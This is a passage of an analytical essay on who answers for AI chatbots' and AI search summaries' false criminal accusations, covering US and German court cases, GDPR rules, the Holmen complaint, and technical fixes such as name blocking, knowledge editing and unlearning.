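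In a second case, a doctor and former university hospital professor learned on August 28, 2026 that Google's AI Mode, a version of search that writes longer answers, was attributing another former professor's past to him. It said that his employer had suspended him and a court had convicted him, and it listed several employment lawsuits, according to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on September 15 also failed. On September 24, the regional court in Aachen prohibited the statements, relying on the Munich decision. The court had a sworn statement from the doctor and already knew that the criminal case was against someone else.

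The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. They believed the AI would have identified the statements as false. That may have been true here, but the method is risky because a model might also label a true report of a conviction false when the convicted person disputes it. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court had in mind, is a better test.

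Unflattering AI answers can still be lawful. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected plastic surgeons' challenge to an AI Overview about a procedure because it was "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. The Munich approach is also unsettled. Google said in June 2026 that it planned to appeal, calling the errors specific and narrow, and no appeal decision had surfaced by early December. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the Munich ruling and a Berlin ruling from days later as part of an emerging debate.

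### Do warnings protect the company?

Warnings helped OpenAI because the evidence showed that the only relevant reader had seen them and had other reasons for doubt. Google has tried to extend this defense to all users of its search engine. According to Mealey's in *Google* (2026), the company argued in a January 2026 brief in Keene's case that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts.

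Neither US judge has accepted or finally rejected that argument. Starbuck's complaint did not mention a disclaimer, and Adams refused to assume what any disclaimer said or who saw it. Keene's lawyer ran test searches and says that no disclaimer appeared, so Durkin left the dispute for later. But Durkin did find *Walters* a poor comparison, because someone who types a name into a search engine wants facts and has not asked an AI to draft anything. He also rejected Google's argument that readers could click through to Wikipedia and discover the mistake, reasoning that a citation suggests they can rely on the summary without further research.

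The Munich court went further. When Google argued that users know AI answers are unreliable, the judges replied that the Overview contained confident claims and no hint of other interpretations. They also observed that this argument reflected badly on Google's product.

Durkin's view of readers seems more realistic than Google's, at least for search. It also fits *Erickson*, where First Advantage's warning worked because it was specific. A landlord can't learn from a line saying that AI "may include mistakes" whether this tenant has this conviction. An answer with the warning "this article gives only a name, and may describe someone else" would be more useful to the landlord and would also give the company a better defense.

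### What does a complaint change?

In the US cases, a complaint to the company matters mainly as evidence of the company's state of mind. Nobody had told OpenAI about the accusation against Walters before Riehl saw it. Starbuck and Keene both say they warned Google first, which gives them a way to prove actual malice that Walters didn't have.

It is still uncertain how widely that approach will apply. Google can argue that knowing about an earlier false answer is different from knowing about a new one. That argument is fairly good if the accusation has changed, as when the false claim about Starbuck changed from a restraining order to a shooting, but weak if the product repeats the same claim, such as a life sentence in the same town. A complaint also has to reach someone who can act on it. Adams was willing to suppose that Google's lawyers might be among those responsible for its AI, but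 that will need evidence.

Under the Munich court's theory, Google was responsible even before anyone complained. The Aachen court relied on that theory but also stressed that Google knew about the error and had refused to fix it. In the Munich case, Google replied to the publishers' first letter that it could not process complaints sent to that address. The publishers resubmitted their complaint through an online form, and Google asked for more information three weeks after the first letter. Meanwhile, a new search still produced much the same accusations.

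Companies can sometimes act faster than courts. UTS (2026) reports that Google's AI summary named a Sydney newspaper illustrator as the alleged murderer of a three-year-old because the illustrator's name appeared on an illustration for a story about the case. Google quickly corrected the summary.

### Whose statement is it?

The Munich court answered this question directly, but the US rulings did not. Adams did not have to decide it because of Google's assumption in Starbuck's case, and Durkin's published reasoning is about how readers understand an Overview. Section 230 looks like a weak defense in both cases, since Starbuck says Google's AI invented its sources and Keene says Wikipedia never mentioned a life sentence.

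In each of these cases, the company that trained the model also ran the product, so the decisions give little guidance on a startup that builds a tenant-screening chatbot on another company's model. The Munich court stressed Google's control over both the service and its algorithms, but a startup may control only the service. An American judge would have to ask separately what each company knew.

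### People whom defamation law does not help

The plaintiffs in these cases all found out about the AI's accusations against them, often from a friend, colleague or stranger, but the Virginia woman might never find out. A landlord who reads that she is a burglar can rent the apartment to someone else. Defamation law doesn't require him to explain why, and the FCRA probably doesn't either if he used an ordinary chatbot.

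Someone who finds a false answer may still be unable to identify anyone else who read it. Courts usually presume that a newspaper article had readers, so the plaintiff doesn't have to produce any. Adams cited *Fernandez v. RentGrow*, the tenant-screening case, for that rule. That presumption is harder to apply to a chatbot, which may write a different answer for each user. A screenshot of what the Virginia woman saw at home doesn't show what the landlord saw. The company's logs might, but she would normally have to survive a motion to dismiss before she could demand them.

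Public figures can usually find people who read a false accusation against them, but they must prove actual malice. This requirement can apply even to people with only modest fame. Bot Mutiny reports that the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, someone prominent in connection with a particular subject, so he has to prove actual malice even though he is suing over murders he had nothing to do with. The rule protects reporters who make honest mistakes about important people. When applied to a language model, it can protect a company from liability for a false accusation because no human considered whether the accusation was true.

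### Two proposals

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who reported the Battle case, argued in *Large Libel Models* (2023) that once someone tells a company its model is producing a particular false accusation, the company should have to take reasonable steps to stop it. If it does nothing, a court could find that it knowingly or recklessly continued to publish a falsehood. Volokh would also allow some negligence claims by private people who can prove actual losses. His notice rule fits existing law well and does not require a company to check billions of answers in advance. Starbuck and Keene are now making a similar argument.

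The objection is that people who don't know about the answer will give notice too late or never. Relying on notice also makes the company judge complaints. Someone with a real fraud conviction could send a letter denying it, and a cautious company might suppress the truth, particularly if it responds by blocking the person's name. Requiring a court record or sworn statement, as the Aachen doctor supplied, would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

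Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue that AI companies should not have blanket immunity, but also that existing law presents plaintiffs with many obstacles. They think liability should depend on technical details, such as how a system produced the statement and what safeguards its maker used, and that courts should consider which designs their rulings will encourage. The concern about incentives is sound. For example, a company that is liable only for errors it knew about has a reason not to look for them.

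But a rule that depends on technical details favors the party with access to them. An ordinary plaintiff cannot inspect the model, the search results it received or the filters that failed, and may not be able to afford an expert who can. Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert, and he lost. A court could ease this problem by requiring the company to explain how its system came to report a false conviction once the plaintiff has shown that the conviction does not exist.

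## What does European data protection law require?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, applies to almost any organization that handles information about an identifiable person. Norway, which is outside the EU, applies it too. A company can break the GDPR's accuracy rule even if nobody has acted on the false statement. Unlike a defamation claim, a breach doesn't require that anyone other than the person accused has read the statement.

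### The four articles

Under the GDPR, "processing" covers nearly anything an organization does with personal data, including storing it or showing it to someone. The organization that decides why and how to process the data is the "controller". Four of the regulation's articles matter most for legal histories.

| Article | What it requires | Nearest FCRA rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(d), accuracy | The controller must keep data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay | Reasonable procedures |
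| 10, criminal convictions and offenses | Only an official authority, or someone whom EU or national law authorizes with safeguards, may process this data | None |
| 16, rectification | The controller must correct inaccurate data about a person who asks, and complete incomplete data | Reinvestigation |
| 17, erasure | The controller must delete data on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, unless free expression or another exception requires keeping it | Deletion of false or unverifiable items |

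The accuracy principle resembles the FCRA standard in that a controller that took every reasonable step to avoid an error has not necessarily broken the law when one occurs. But the GDPR, unlike the FCRA, applies even if nobody intends to use the data for a decision about the person. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the US Supreme Court rejected the claims of 6,332 people because TransUnion had never sent their false terrorist alerts to anyone else. Under the GDPR, storing such an alert counts as processing, so each of them could have demanded a correction, but they would have needed to show actual damage to get compensation.

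Article 10 also allows only an official authority to control a comprehensive register of criminal convictions. A private database of 600 million criminal records, like the one an American company advertised, would be very hard to run lawfully in Europe. A European employer who types an applicant's name into a chatbot to look for convictions is probably processing criminal data under Article 10 and needs a law that allows it. The same search in the United States probably falls outside the FCRA.

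A controller normally has one month to respond to a request, or three if the request is complex. It must also pass corrections on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The regulation exempts purely personal use, and countries must make exceptions for journalism.

### Putting the current legal position first

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided how these articles apply to a chatbot's account of someone's crimes, but it has decided how they apply to search engines. In *GC and Others* (2019), four people had asked Google to remove links that appeared when someone searched for their names. French investigators had questioned one of them, BH, in a case opened in 1995 about the funding of a political party. He was discharged in 2010, but most of the linked articles dated from the start of the case and did not mention how it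 ended. Another, ED, had received a seven-year sentence for sexual assaults on children. Google refused all four requests, and France's data protection regulator closed the resulting complaints.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 10 of the GDPR covers information about an investigation or trial whether or not the person was found to have committed the offense. When someone asks a search engine to remove a link to information about an outdated stage of a case, the company must weigh factors such as the seriousness of the offense, the outcome, the time elapsed and the person's role in public life. The person does not have to show that the link harmed them.

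Even if the public's interest justifies keeping the link, the company must rearrange the results so that "the overall picture it gives the internet user reflects the current legal position". In particular, pages that report the current position must come first. The company must do this no later than when it handles the person's request.

BH's situation resembled that of Lorraine Martin, who lost her suit over old arrest stories partly because the American court assumed readers know that some arrests don't lead to convictions. The European court did not rely on readers to guess how a case ended.

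An AI product can begin its answer with the outcome of a case, whereas a search engine has to reorder its results. In one respect this is easier for the AI product. If no newspaper reported that prosecutors dropped the Virginia woman's burglary charge, a search engine may have no page to put first, but an AI product that had seen the court file could still state the outcome.

Article 10 is harder to transfer from search engines to chatbots. If it applied to search engines in full, Google might need legal authorization before indexing a crime story. The court avoided this by holding that the restriction applies to a search engine only when someone asks it to review a link. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) notes that nobody had settled which exception to the ban on processing sensitive data Google relied on. The court reasoned that a search engine is responsible for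 displaying a link, not for the data on someone else's page. That reasoning fits a chatbot poorly, because the chatbot writes "she was convicted" itself. On a strict reading, a chatbot company would need specific legal authority to mention anyone's conviction, even a prime minister's. Courts would probably avoid that result on free expression grounds, but private individuals would have a good argument for the strict reading.

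### Who has to prove that a statement is false?

In *TU and RE v. Google* (2022), a couple asked Google to remove links to three articles that criticized the investment model of several companies, along with thumbnail photographs of themselves. TU held leading positions in the companies, and RE was his partner. They said the articles contained false claims. Google refused, saying it did not know whether the articles were inaccurate. A German court asked the CJEU whether the couple should first have sued the website that published the articles.

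In Case C-460/20, the CJEU held that a person who asks a search engine to remove links to inaccurate information must prove the inaccuracy, but only with evidence they could reasonably be expected to find. The outcome therefore depends on what the person can show. *Introductory Note to Case C-460/20* reprints the judgment with a commentary by the legal scholar Ulgen.

| What the person shows | What the search engine must do |
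|---|---|
| Evidence that a significant part of the page is manifestly inaccurate | Remove the link |
| A court decision against the website, finding a significant part at least apparently inaccurate | Remove the link |
| An error in a minor detail | Nothing, because removal would be disproportionate |
| A claim of falsehood that the evidence does not make obvious | Nothing, but the person can go to a regulator or court |
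| Pending proceedings over the page's accuracy | Add a warning to the results |

A search engine company does not have to investigate or question the website's publisher. According to the CJEU's digest of the case, the court worried that a company with that duty would remove links almost automatically to avoid the work. But once a significant part of a page proves to be false, the public's right to information no longer counts in favor of keeping the link.

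Ulgen objects that "manifest inaccuracy" is a high standard that search engines can interpret for themselves. She notes that the court did not consider Article 18, which lets a person have processing suspended while the controller checks disputed data. Both criticisms are fair, and the couple's case shows how demanding the standard is. In May 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Google keep the links. One article had too little to do with TU, and the couple had not proved that the other two were obviously wrong, according to Der Titelschutz Anzeiger (2023), a trade gazette. They won only on the thumbnails, which Google had displayed without context, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A Munich court dismissed another man's claim that year because merely asserting that an article is false is not enough, according to Gesetze Bayern (2023), Bavaria's legal database.

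The FCRA gives people more protection on this point, because a background-check company must delete a disputed item that it cannot verify, whereas under *TU and RE* a doubtful article stays in the search results.

The European rule makes sense for a search engine, because removing a link makes someone else's writing harder to find. When a chatbot invents a conviction, removing the claim doesn't affect anyone else's writing, and there is no publisher to consult. The GDPR also requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply with the accuracy principle. A company whose product wrote the accusation should therefore have to show where it came from, particularly if other courts follow the Munich judges who treated an AI Overview as Google's own content. The search engine rule fits better when an AI product faithfully summarizes an incorrect newspaper story.

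### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who has never held public office or been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it replied that he was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said that a court had convicted him of murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison, Norway's maximum.

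None of this happened, but some of the background was right. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to a real gap between two of his own. A stranger who found that those details were correct might have believed the rest. They also make it less likely that the system confused him with someone of the same name, since the answer seems to have combined facts about him with crimes he did not commit.

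On March 20, 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for Holmen with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. The complaint alleges a single violation, of the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) (noyb, 2025). It asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so it produces accurate results about him, to restrict the processing of his data during the investigation, and to impose a fine. GDPR fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*.

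Holmen is the only person known to have seen the answer. That would probably have defeated a defamation claim in the United States, but it doesn't matter under the GDPR.

He had complained to OpenAI before going to the regulator. According to noyb, the company sent a "template-answer" that did not address his request. *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, from heise online, reports that ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI released a model that searches the web. noyb attributes the change to the web search, so OpenAI may not have corrected anything in the model.

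noyb also quotes OpenAI's warning that its output "may not always be accurate", and treats it as an admission that ChatGPT cannot comply with the accuracy principle. That goes too far, because Article 5(1)(d) requires reasonable steps, not a perfect record. The template reply is better evidence for noyb. A company that has received a specific complaint about an invented double murder can reasonably do more than send a standard letter.

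The regulators have published no decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with a European base deals mainly with the regulator in the country where that base is. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* describes how OpenAI moved its European data processing to Ireland, which put it under Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by arguing that the Irish office mostly did sales work and had no real control over the model, but it did not succeed. By June 30, 2025, the Irish commission was leading the case. In November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, and its log had no newer entry.

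A case listed as pending may still be progressing, since the log records only what noyb has heard. But the Data Protection Commission can act quickly. In February 2026 it opened a large-scale inquiry into X within weeks of reports that the company's chatbot, Grok, could produce sexualized images of real people. A German court also took less than a month to stop Google's false claims about the doctor in Aachen. For someone trying to stop a single false answer, a court order may be more practical than a complaint to a regulator.

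### Does a model contain personal data?

noyb wants OpenAI to change its model, and not merely to block the answer. Whether the GDPR requires that depends partly on whether the numbers inside a model, its parameters, count as personal data.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models don't contain personal data, so storing one is not processing personal data. Training breaks text into fragments and records mathematical relationships among them, so a model has no entry for a particular person that anyone could open and edit. Under the commissioner's position, as summarized in Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation and*, people can still seek correction or deletion of an AI system's inputs and outputs.

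The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, declined to adopt a general rule. In an opinion requested by the Irish commission, the board said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous (EDPB, 2024). A model qualifies only if the risk that someone could extract personal data used in training, or obtain it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Germany's federal commissioner also differs from Hamburg in emphasis, noting that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025).

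The law firm VISCHER (2024) took a position between the two, arguing that a model contains only the few personal facts that appeared often enough in training to be memorized, and that the user's prompt retrieves them. This fits what is known about model memory. If a model reliably states a politician's conviction, it contains that fact for the politician's purposes, but it may contain nothing usable about most private people.

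The dispute probably matters less for Holmen than it first appears. The murders were presumably never in the training text, so there may be no stored record of them to erase. What ChatGPT wrote about him is personal data on either view, and IAPP's *Do LLMs store personal data?* calls storage the wrong question. Hamburg's approach would let OpenAI comply by stopping the product from giving the answer. The EDPB's approach could support an order to change the model as well, if prompts can extract his data from it.

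Whether a model's parameters contain personal data matters more when the model memorized a real conviction before a court or statute closed the record. If the parameters contain the conviction, the right to erasure may apply to the model itself, and every company that has downloaded a copy could have duties of its own. If the Hamburg data protection authority is right that language models do not store personal data, only the companies that run products on the model would have to act, and each could comply by using a filter.

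In 2024 a public figure complained that ChatGPT kept getting his birthday wrong. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports noyb's claim that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because correction was not possible. The company offered only to block certain prompts, heise online reports. An EDPB task force rejected this kind of defense in May 2024, stating that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*. Whether a company can remove a false statement from a model is a separate, technical question.

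### Proposed changes and the AI Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would keep the accuracy principle and the rights to rectification and erasure, but it would narrow the definition of personal data. Information about a person would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying them. A developer could use that definition to argue that a model's parameters are not personal data in its hands. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject the narrower definition.

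Another part of the proposal would require a developer who finds sensitive data in a trained model to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's answers. The provision covers categories such as health and political opinions, which the GDPR treats separately from criminal records, but the same compromise would be sensible for convictions.

The EU's AI Act adds little for someone in Holmen's position because it does not give people a right to have false statements about themselves corrected. It regulates AI systems mainly according to their use and leaves the GDPR's rights intact. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training content.

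The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and requires their makers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Employers must tell applicants that they are using such a system, and applicants significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. Like the FCRA's protections, these depend on someone making a decision about the person. They also leave out most renters, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not a private landlord's choice of tenant.

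## Can a false statement be removed from an AI system?

A background-check company can delete a false conviction from someone's file, but a chatbot company often has no entry to delete, because the false statement may come from the model's parameters, a web page, or the way the model combined the two. The chatbot company can still intervene at several points between the training text and the answer the user sees.

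| Correction | How it works | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name | Software stops any answer that involves the name | Every statement about the person, true or false |
| Filtering outputs | Software checks each draft answer for a particular claim | A known accusation in recognizable wording |
| Excluding or re-ranking pages | The search step drops a bad page or puts a better one first | Errors that begin with a false or outdated page |
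| Adding a verified correction | The product gives the model a checked statement along with the question | A known error about someone the product can identify |
| Editing parameters | Engineers change numbers inside the model so that it gives a different answer | A specific fact that the model learned wrongly |
| Unlearning | Engineers train the model further to suppress what it learned | Memorized information, such as a sealed conviction |
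| Retraining | The developer removes text from the training data and trains the model again | Whatever the model learned only from that text |

### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late 2024, when people asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?", it began an answer, erased it and showed an error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Users soon found five more names that had the same effect, listed in Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* as Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media found that typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced the error.

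ChatGPT had falsely described Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty of bribery. A Techdirt reader noticed the block on his name about a month after he threatened to sue, so OpenAI apparently removed the accusation by blocking his name. Turley, a law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. Scorza, an Italian lawyer, had written about using the GDPR to delete his data. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, said he had never asked for a block, and nobody seems to know why the name of Faber, a television news anchor, was also blocked.

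OpenAI said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The company soon restored that name, but the other names still caused errors, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

A block like this stops the false accusation, but it also stops everything else the system could say about the person. Turley said it was chilling for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased", as quoted in The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024).

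Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. One David Mayer, a theater professor in Manchester, had trouble with travel and bank transactions until he died in 2023, aged 94, because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had once used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether its block on the name was related to him. If it was, the fix for a namesake error treated every David Mayer as the same person. A block on "David Smith" would affect many thousands of people in the United States. Adding a birth date or town to the rule would help only when the question or answer included one.

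A landlord who gets an error message for one applicant out of twenty may suspect that the applicant has something to hide, just as they might if the system refused to answer about a sealed record.

### A block that did not hold

Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, before he sued Google. He alleges in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025) that Meta's chatbot falsely told people he had taken part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol and faced a misdemeanor charge over it. He says he was at home in Tennessee that day and has never been arrested.

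Starbuck notified Meta on August 5, 2024, the day he learned of the claims. On August 23, Meta's lawyer told Starbuck's lawyer that the company had made "enhancements" and considered the matter closed. In December, after Meta released a new version of its model, the chatbot repeated the accusations to a relative and a colleague. By April 2025, it was answering written questions about him with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now."

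According to the complaint, the accusations still appeared when a user did not type Starbuck's full name. When Starbuck asked who had changed diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply, the chatbot named him, and its next answer linked him to the riot. He also said that Meta's products included his name in news stories and that users could then ask for more about him (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). The voice version of the chatbot apparently had no block. It told a colleague that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

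These are one side's allegations, but Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, publicly apologized that the company's fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

OpenAI's block seems to have been harder to get around than Meta's. Zittrain said that ChatGPT also broke down when his name was the answer to a question, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2024), which he directs. Meta could have checked its answers the same way, including in its voice product. But a more thorough block also withholds more true information and affects more people who share the name.

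### Filters and web pages

A narrower filter would be designed to block only the accusation. For Starbuck, software could look for his name near words such as "riot" or "charged". But it would miss "he did time for what happened at the Capitol" and block the true statement "Starbuck was never charged". A second language model could judge the meaning of each draft instead, but it would also make mistakes. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, expect even sophisticated filters to block both too much and too little.

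Filters are also part of a particular product, so a startup that builds a tenant-screening tool on another company's model doesn't automatically get the filters from that company's chatbot.

When an error comes from a web page, the company can exclude the page or rank a better one above it. This would work for the Virginia woman's old burglary story while her court file stays open. It would not have helped Jeffery Battle, because Bing's summary merged accurate pages about two different men. Binns and Edwards also warn that a model can summarize good sources badly or add information from its training. If the company excludes the only page about a private person, the model may answer from its training data instead.

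### Giving the model a correction to read

A company can also write the correction itself. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a simple version of this approach with twelve published methods for updating what a model knows. The simple version stores corrections as ordinary text, searches them when a question arrives, and adds any relevant ones to the prompt. If it finds none, the model answers as usual.

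Putting the correction in the model's input worked better than changing its parameters in every setting tested, including after many corrections in a row. The models were small and the corrections concerned general facts and events, but the result makes sense because the model only has to use a sentence it has been given.

In a favorable example from Starbuck's complaint, a user asked ChatGPT about the riot, and it searched news and court sources, reported no credible evidence that he was there, and traced the claim to Meta's AI. ChatGPT could find a denial because Starbuck had made one publicly, but a private person would usually need the company to supply one.

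The system also has to retrieve the correction for the right questions. "David Smith has no convictions" is true of one David Smith and false of many others. A question that describes someone without naming them may not retrieve the correction at all. Even a true denial can do harm if the product uses it carelessly, for example by telling a landlord who asked only where the Virginia woman used to work that she is not a burglar. This method can't be used for a sealed conviction, because the correction would disclose it.

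### Changing the model itself

Knowledge editing is meant to change one answer while leaving unrelated answers alone. Many methods look for the parameters that seem to hold a fact and adjust them. In earlier tests, edits succeeded about 96 percent of the time. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that under realistic conditions, edits corrected only 38.5 percent of a small model's wrong answers on average.

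The earlier tests fed the model the correct words as it wrote and cut off its answer at the length of the correct one. Models edited with two recent methods often gave the right answer and then continued with something false, which the cutoff had hidden. In a legal history, such a model could write "Hood was never charged" and then invent a prison sentence.

Edits also interfere with one another. Yang and colleagues found that the average success rate fell to about 10 percent after 1,000 edits in a row. A large AI company could need far more edits than that. Google handled about three million requests to remove search results in the first five years of Europe's right to be forgotten, according to Binns and Edwards.

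A successful edit may leave related claims unchanged. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an earlier study in which models failed to update facts connected to the edited one. An edited model might therefore stop calling Hood guilty but still call him a former prisoner.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found less visible damage. After 1,000 edits, a small model scored the same as before on a standard knowledge test but became worse at choosing which retrieved documents to rely on, even for facts that nobody had edited. A product that uses court records to override a model's memory needs that ability. In three of the five combinations of model and method Anand tested, the model's test score fell to the level of random guessing, although the edits still appeared to work perfectly.

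Unlearning is meant to remove information without replacing it, typically by training the model to do worse on text about a person while preserving its other knowledge. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) made two small models unlearn information about Elon Musk. They then asked multiple-choice questions that described him without naming him, all of which the original models had answered correctly.

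After unlearning, Qwen3-8B still answered 58 to 69 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the method. It wrote Musk's name in its reasoning about nine times out of ten. Llama-3-8B got only 35 to 40 percent right, but unlearning also removed about half or more of its tested knowledge of related people.

Maharjan and Liu call this an "illusion of forgetting", but that description fits only one of the three methods well. With the other two, one measure of Qwen's answers to direct questions about Musk had barely changed either, so they gave less appearance of forgetting. The problem also occurs with lesser-known people. The model stopped writing their names but still answered 60 to 90 percent of the indirect questions correctly.

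The same experiments give some support to name blocking. GPT-5.4's accuracy about lesser-known entertainers fell by about 21 percentage points when the question didn't include a name. A name block may therefore prevent many repeats of an accusation, even if some users find a way around it.

Unlearning is better suited to a sealed conviction that the model memorized than to an invented one, like the one attributed to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, which the model presumably never learned.

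Binns and Edwards consider retraining an effective but fairly costly way to erase data. Training a model in segments can reduce the cost, because the developer has to retrain only the affected segment. Retraining doesn't change copies of the old model that other people have downloaded. The false statement can also enter the next model's training text through news about the complaint, since reporters have to repeat the accusation to explain that it is false.

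### How to tell whether a correction worked

A company can check a database by running every query that might return a deleted entry. It can't do this with a language model, because users can type anything, a small change in wording can change the answer, and the same question can produce different answers. The company can only estimate how often the model still produces the false statement.

Suppose a company applies a fix, asks 300 questions about Hood and sees no repeat of the bribery claim. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no repeat in 300 answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The company can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is no higher than about 1 percent.

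| Questions asked with no repeat | Upper limit on the error rate | Repeats still possible in 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 10 |

The company also needs to know how common the error was before the fix. If it appeared in one answer out of 200, a test of 300 questions would find no errors 22 percent of the time even if the fix did nothing.

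The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and representative of what people ask. Asking "Who is Brian Hood?" 300 times tests only one question. If the product saves and reuses its first answer, the company has run only one test.

A test can miss a serious problem if its questions don't represent what people actually ask. Suppose 90 percent of queries about Starbuck use his name and never produce the accusation, while the other 10 percent only describe him and produce it a fifth of the time. The system would repeat the accusation in 2 percent of all queries, but a test that always used his name would find no errors. A sample of real queries from the company's logs would be more reliable than questions its engineers made up.

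The test should also cover reworded questions and other languages. *OFMU* (2025) reports that two existing unlearning methods did worse on questions that took several steps to answer and on questions in a second language. The paper promotes a competing method, but the weakness is plausible, especially since the Apertus team also got worse results in Serbian when asking about an invented lawsuit.

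A clean test result applies only to the version the company tested. A new model, search index or voice feature can bring the error back. Keene says this happened to him nearly a year after Google apologized. The company therefore has to keep its test questions and run them again after each major change.

### Asking a company for a correction

In 2024, OpenAI's policy let people ask the company to remove or limit access to data about them, according to The Wall Street Journal. A request did not guarantee a correction. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, asked OpenAI to erase his data in 2023 after ChatGPT told people he was dead. He says the company responded by putting a filter on his name. Hanff argued that this was not erasure and demanded that OpenAI delete its models, which it does not seem to have done.

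Meta's support staff misunderstood Starbuck's complaint. Four days after his lawyer wrote to the company, Facebook support replied that Meta did not understand how it could be responsible for the content, and suggested contacting whoever had posted it. That reply might make sense for a Facebook post, but Meta's own chatbot had written these statements. Meanwhile, Meta's outside lawyer was telling Starbuck's lawyer that the company was investigating.

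AI companies' written policies have improved somewhat. Binns and Edwards cite a review of these companies' terms that found very few large providers mentioned data protection in March 2023. A year later most did, but the remedies were still "sketchy and undetailed". The replies to Hanff and Starbuck fell well short of the FCRA's 30-day dispute process. Google's online form did not work much better for the Munich publishers in 2026.

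## What should an AI system have to check, and who should answer for errors?

Suppose a landlord named Keller receives a rental application from Daniel Ortiz. She types his name into an AI product and asks whether he has a criminal record. Keller, Ortiz and the records below are fictional.

The applicant is Daniel Rafael Ortiz, born in March 1991. A court convicted him of shoplifting in 2012 and expunged the conviction in 2023. In June 2021 police arrested him for misdemeanor assault after a fight outside a bar, and a judge dismissed the charge in February 2022. Another man, Daniel Marcos Ortiz, born in 1984, pleaded guilty to felony robbery in the next county in 2017.

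A web search for "Daniel Ortiz" finds a newspaper story about the bar fight, another about the robbery, and an old mugshot site that still lists the shoplifting conviction. The county court's website shows how the assault case ended.

### Four answers

The worst answer simply combines the pages:

> Yes. Daniel Ortiz has convictions for robbery (2017) and shoplifting (2012). Police also arrested him for assault in 2021.

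This gives the applicant another man's felony, discloses a conviction that a court expunged, and leaves out a dismissal.

A different answer could be literally true and do nearly as much damage:

> Police arrested Daniel Ortiz for assault in June 2021. A man named Daniel Ortiz pleaded guilty to felony robbery in 2017. AI can make mistakes, so check important information.

These sentences would pass a test that only compared them with the newspaper stories. But Keller asked about her applicant, so she will probably assume that both sentences describe him. A background report worded this way would probably fail the *Erickson* standard, because it is likely to mislead the person who ordered it.

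To give an acceptable answer, the product has to compare the robber's middle name and age with the applicant's, and look up how the assault case ended. A tenant-screening tool with the applicant's full name and birth date could do both:

> One case matches the applicant's full name and date of birth. It is a misdemeanor assault charge from June 2021, which a judge dismissed in February 2022. The county court's website showed the dismissal on December 4, 2026. The search covered only two counties, so there may be records elsewhere.

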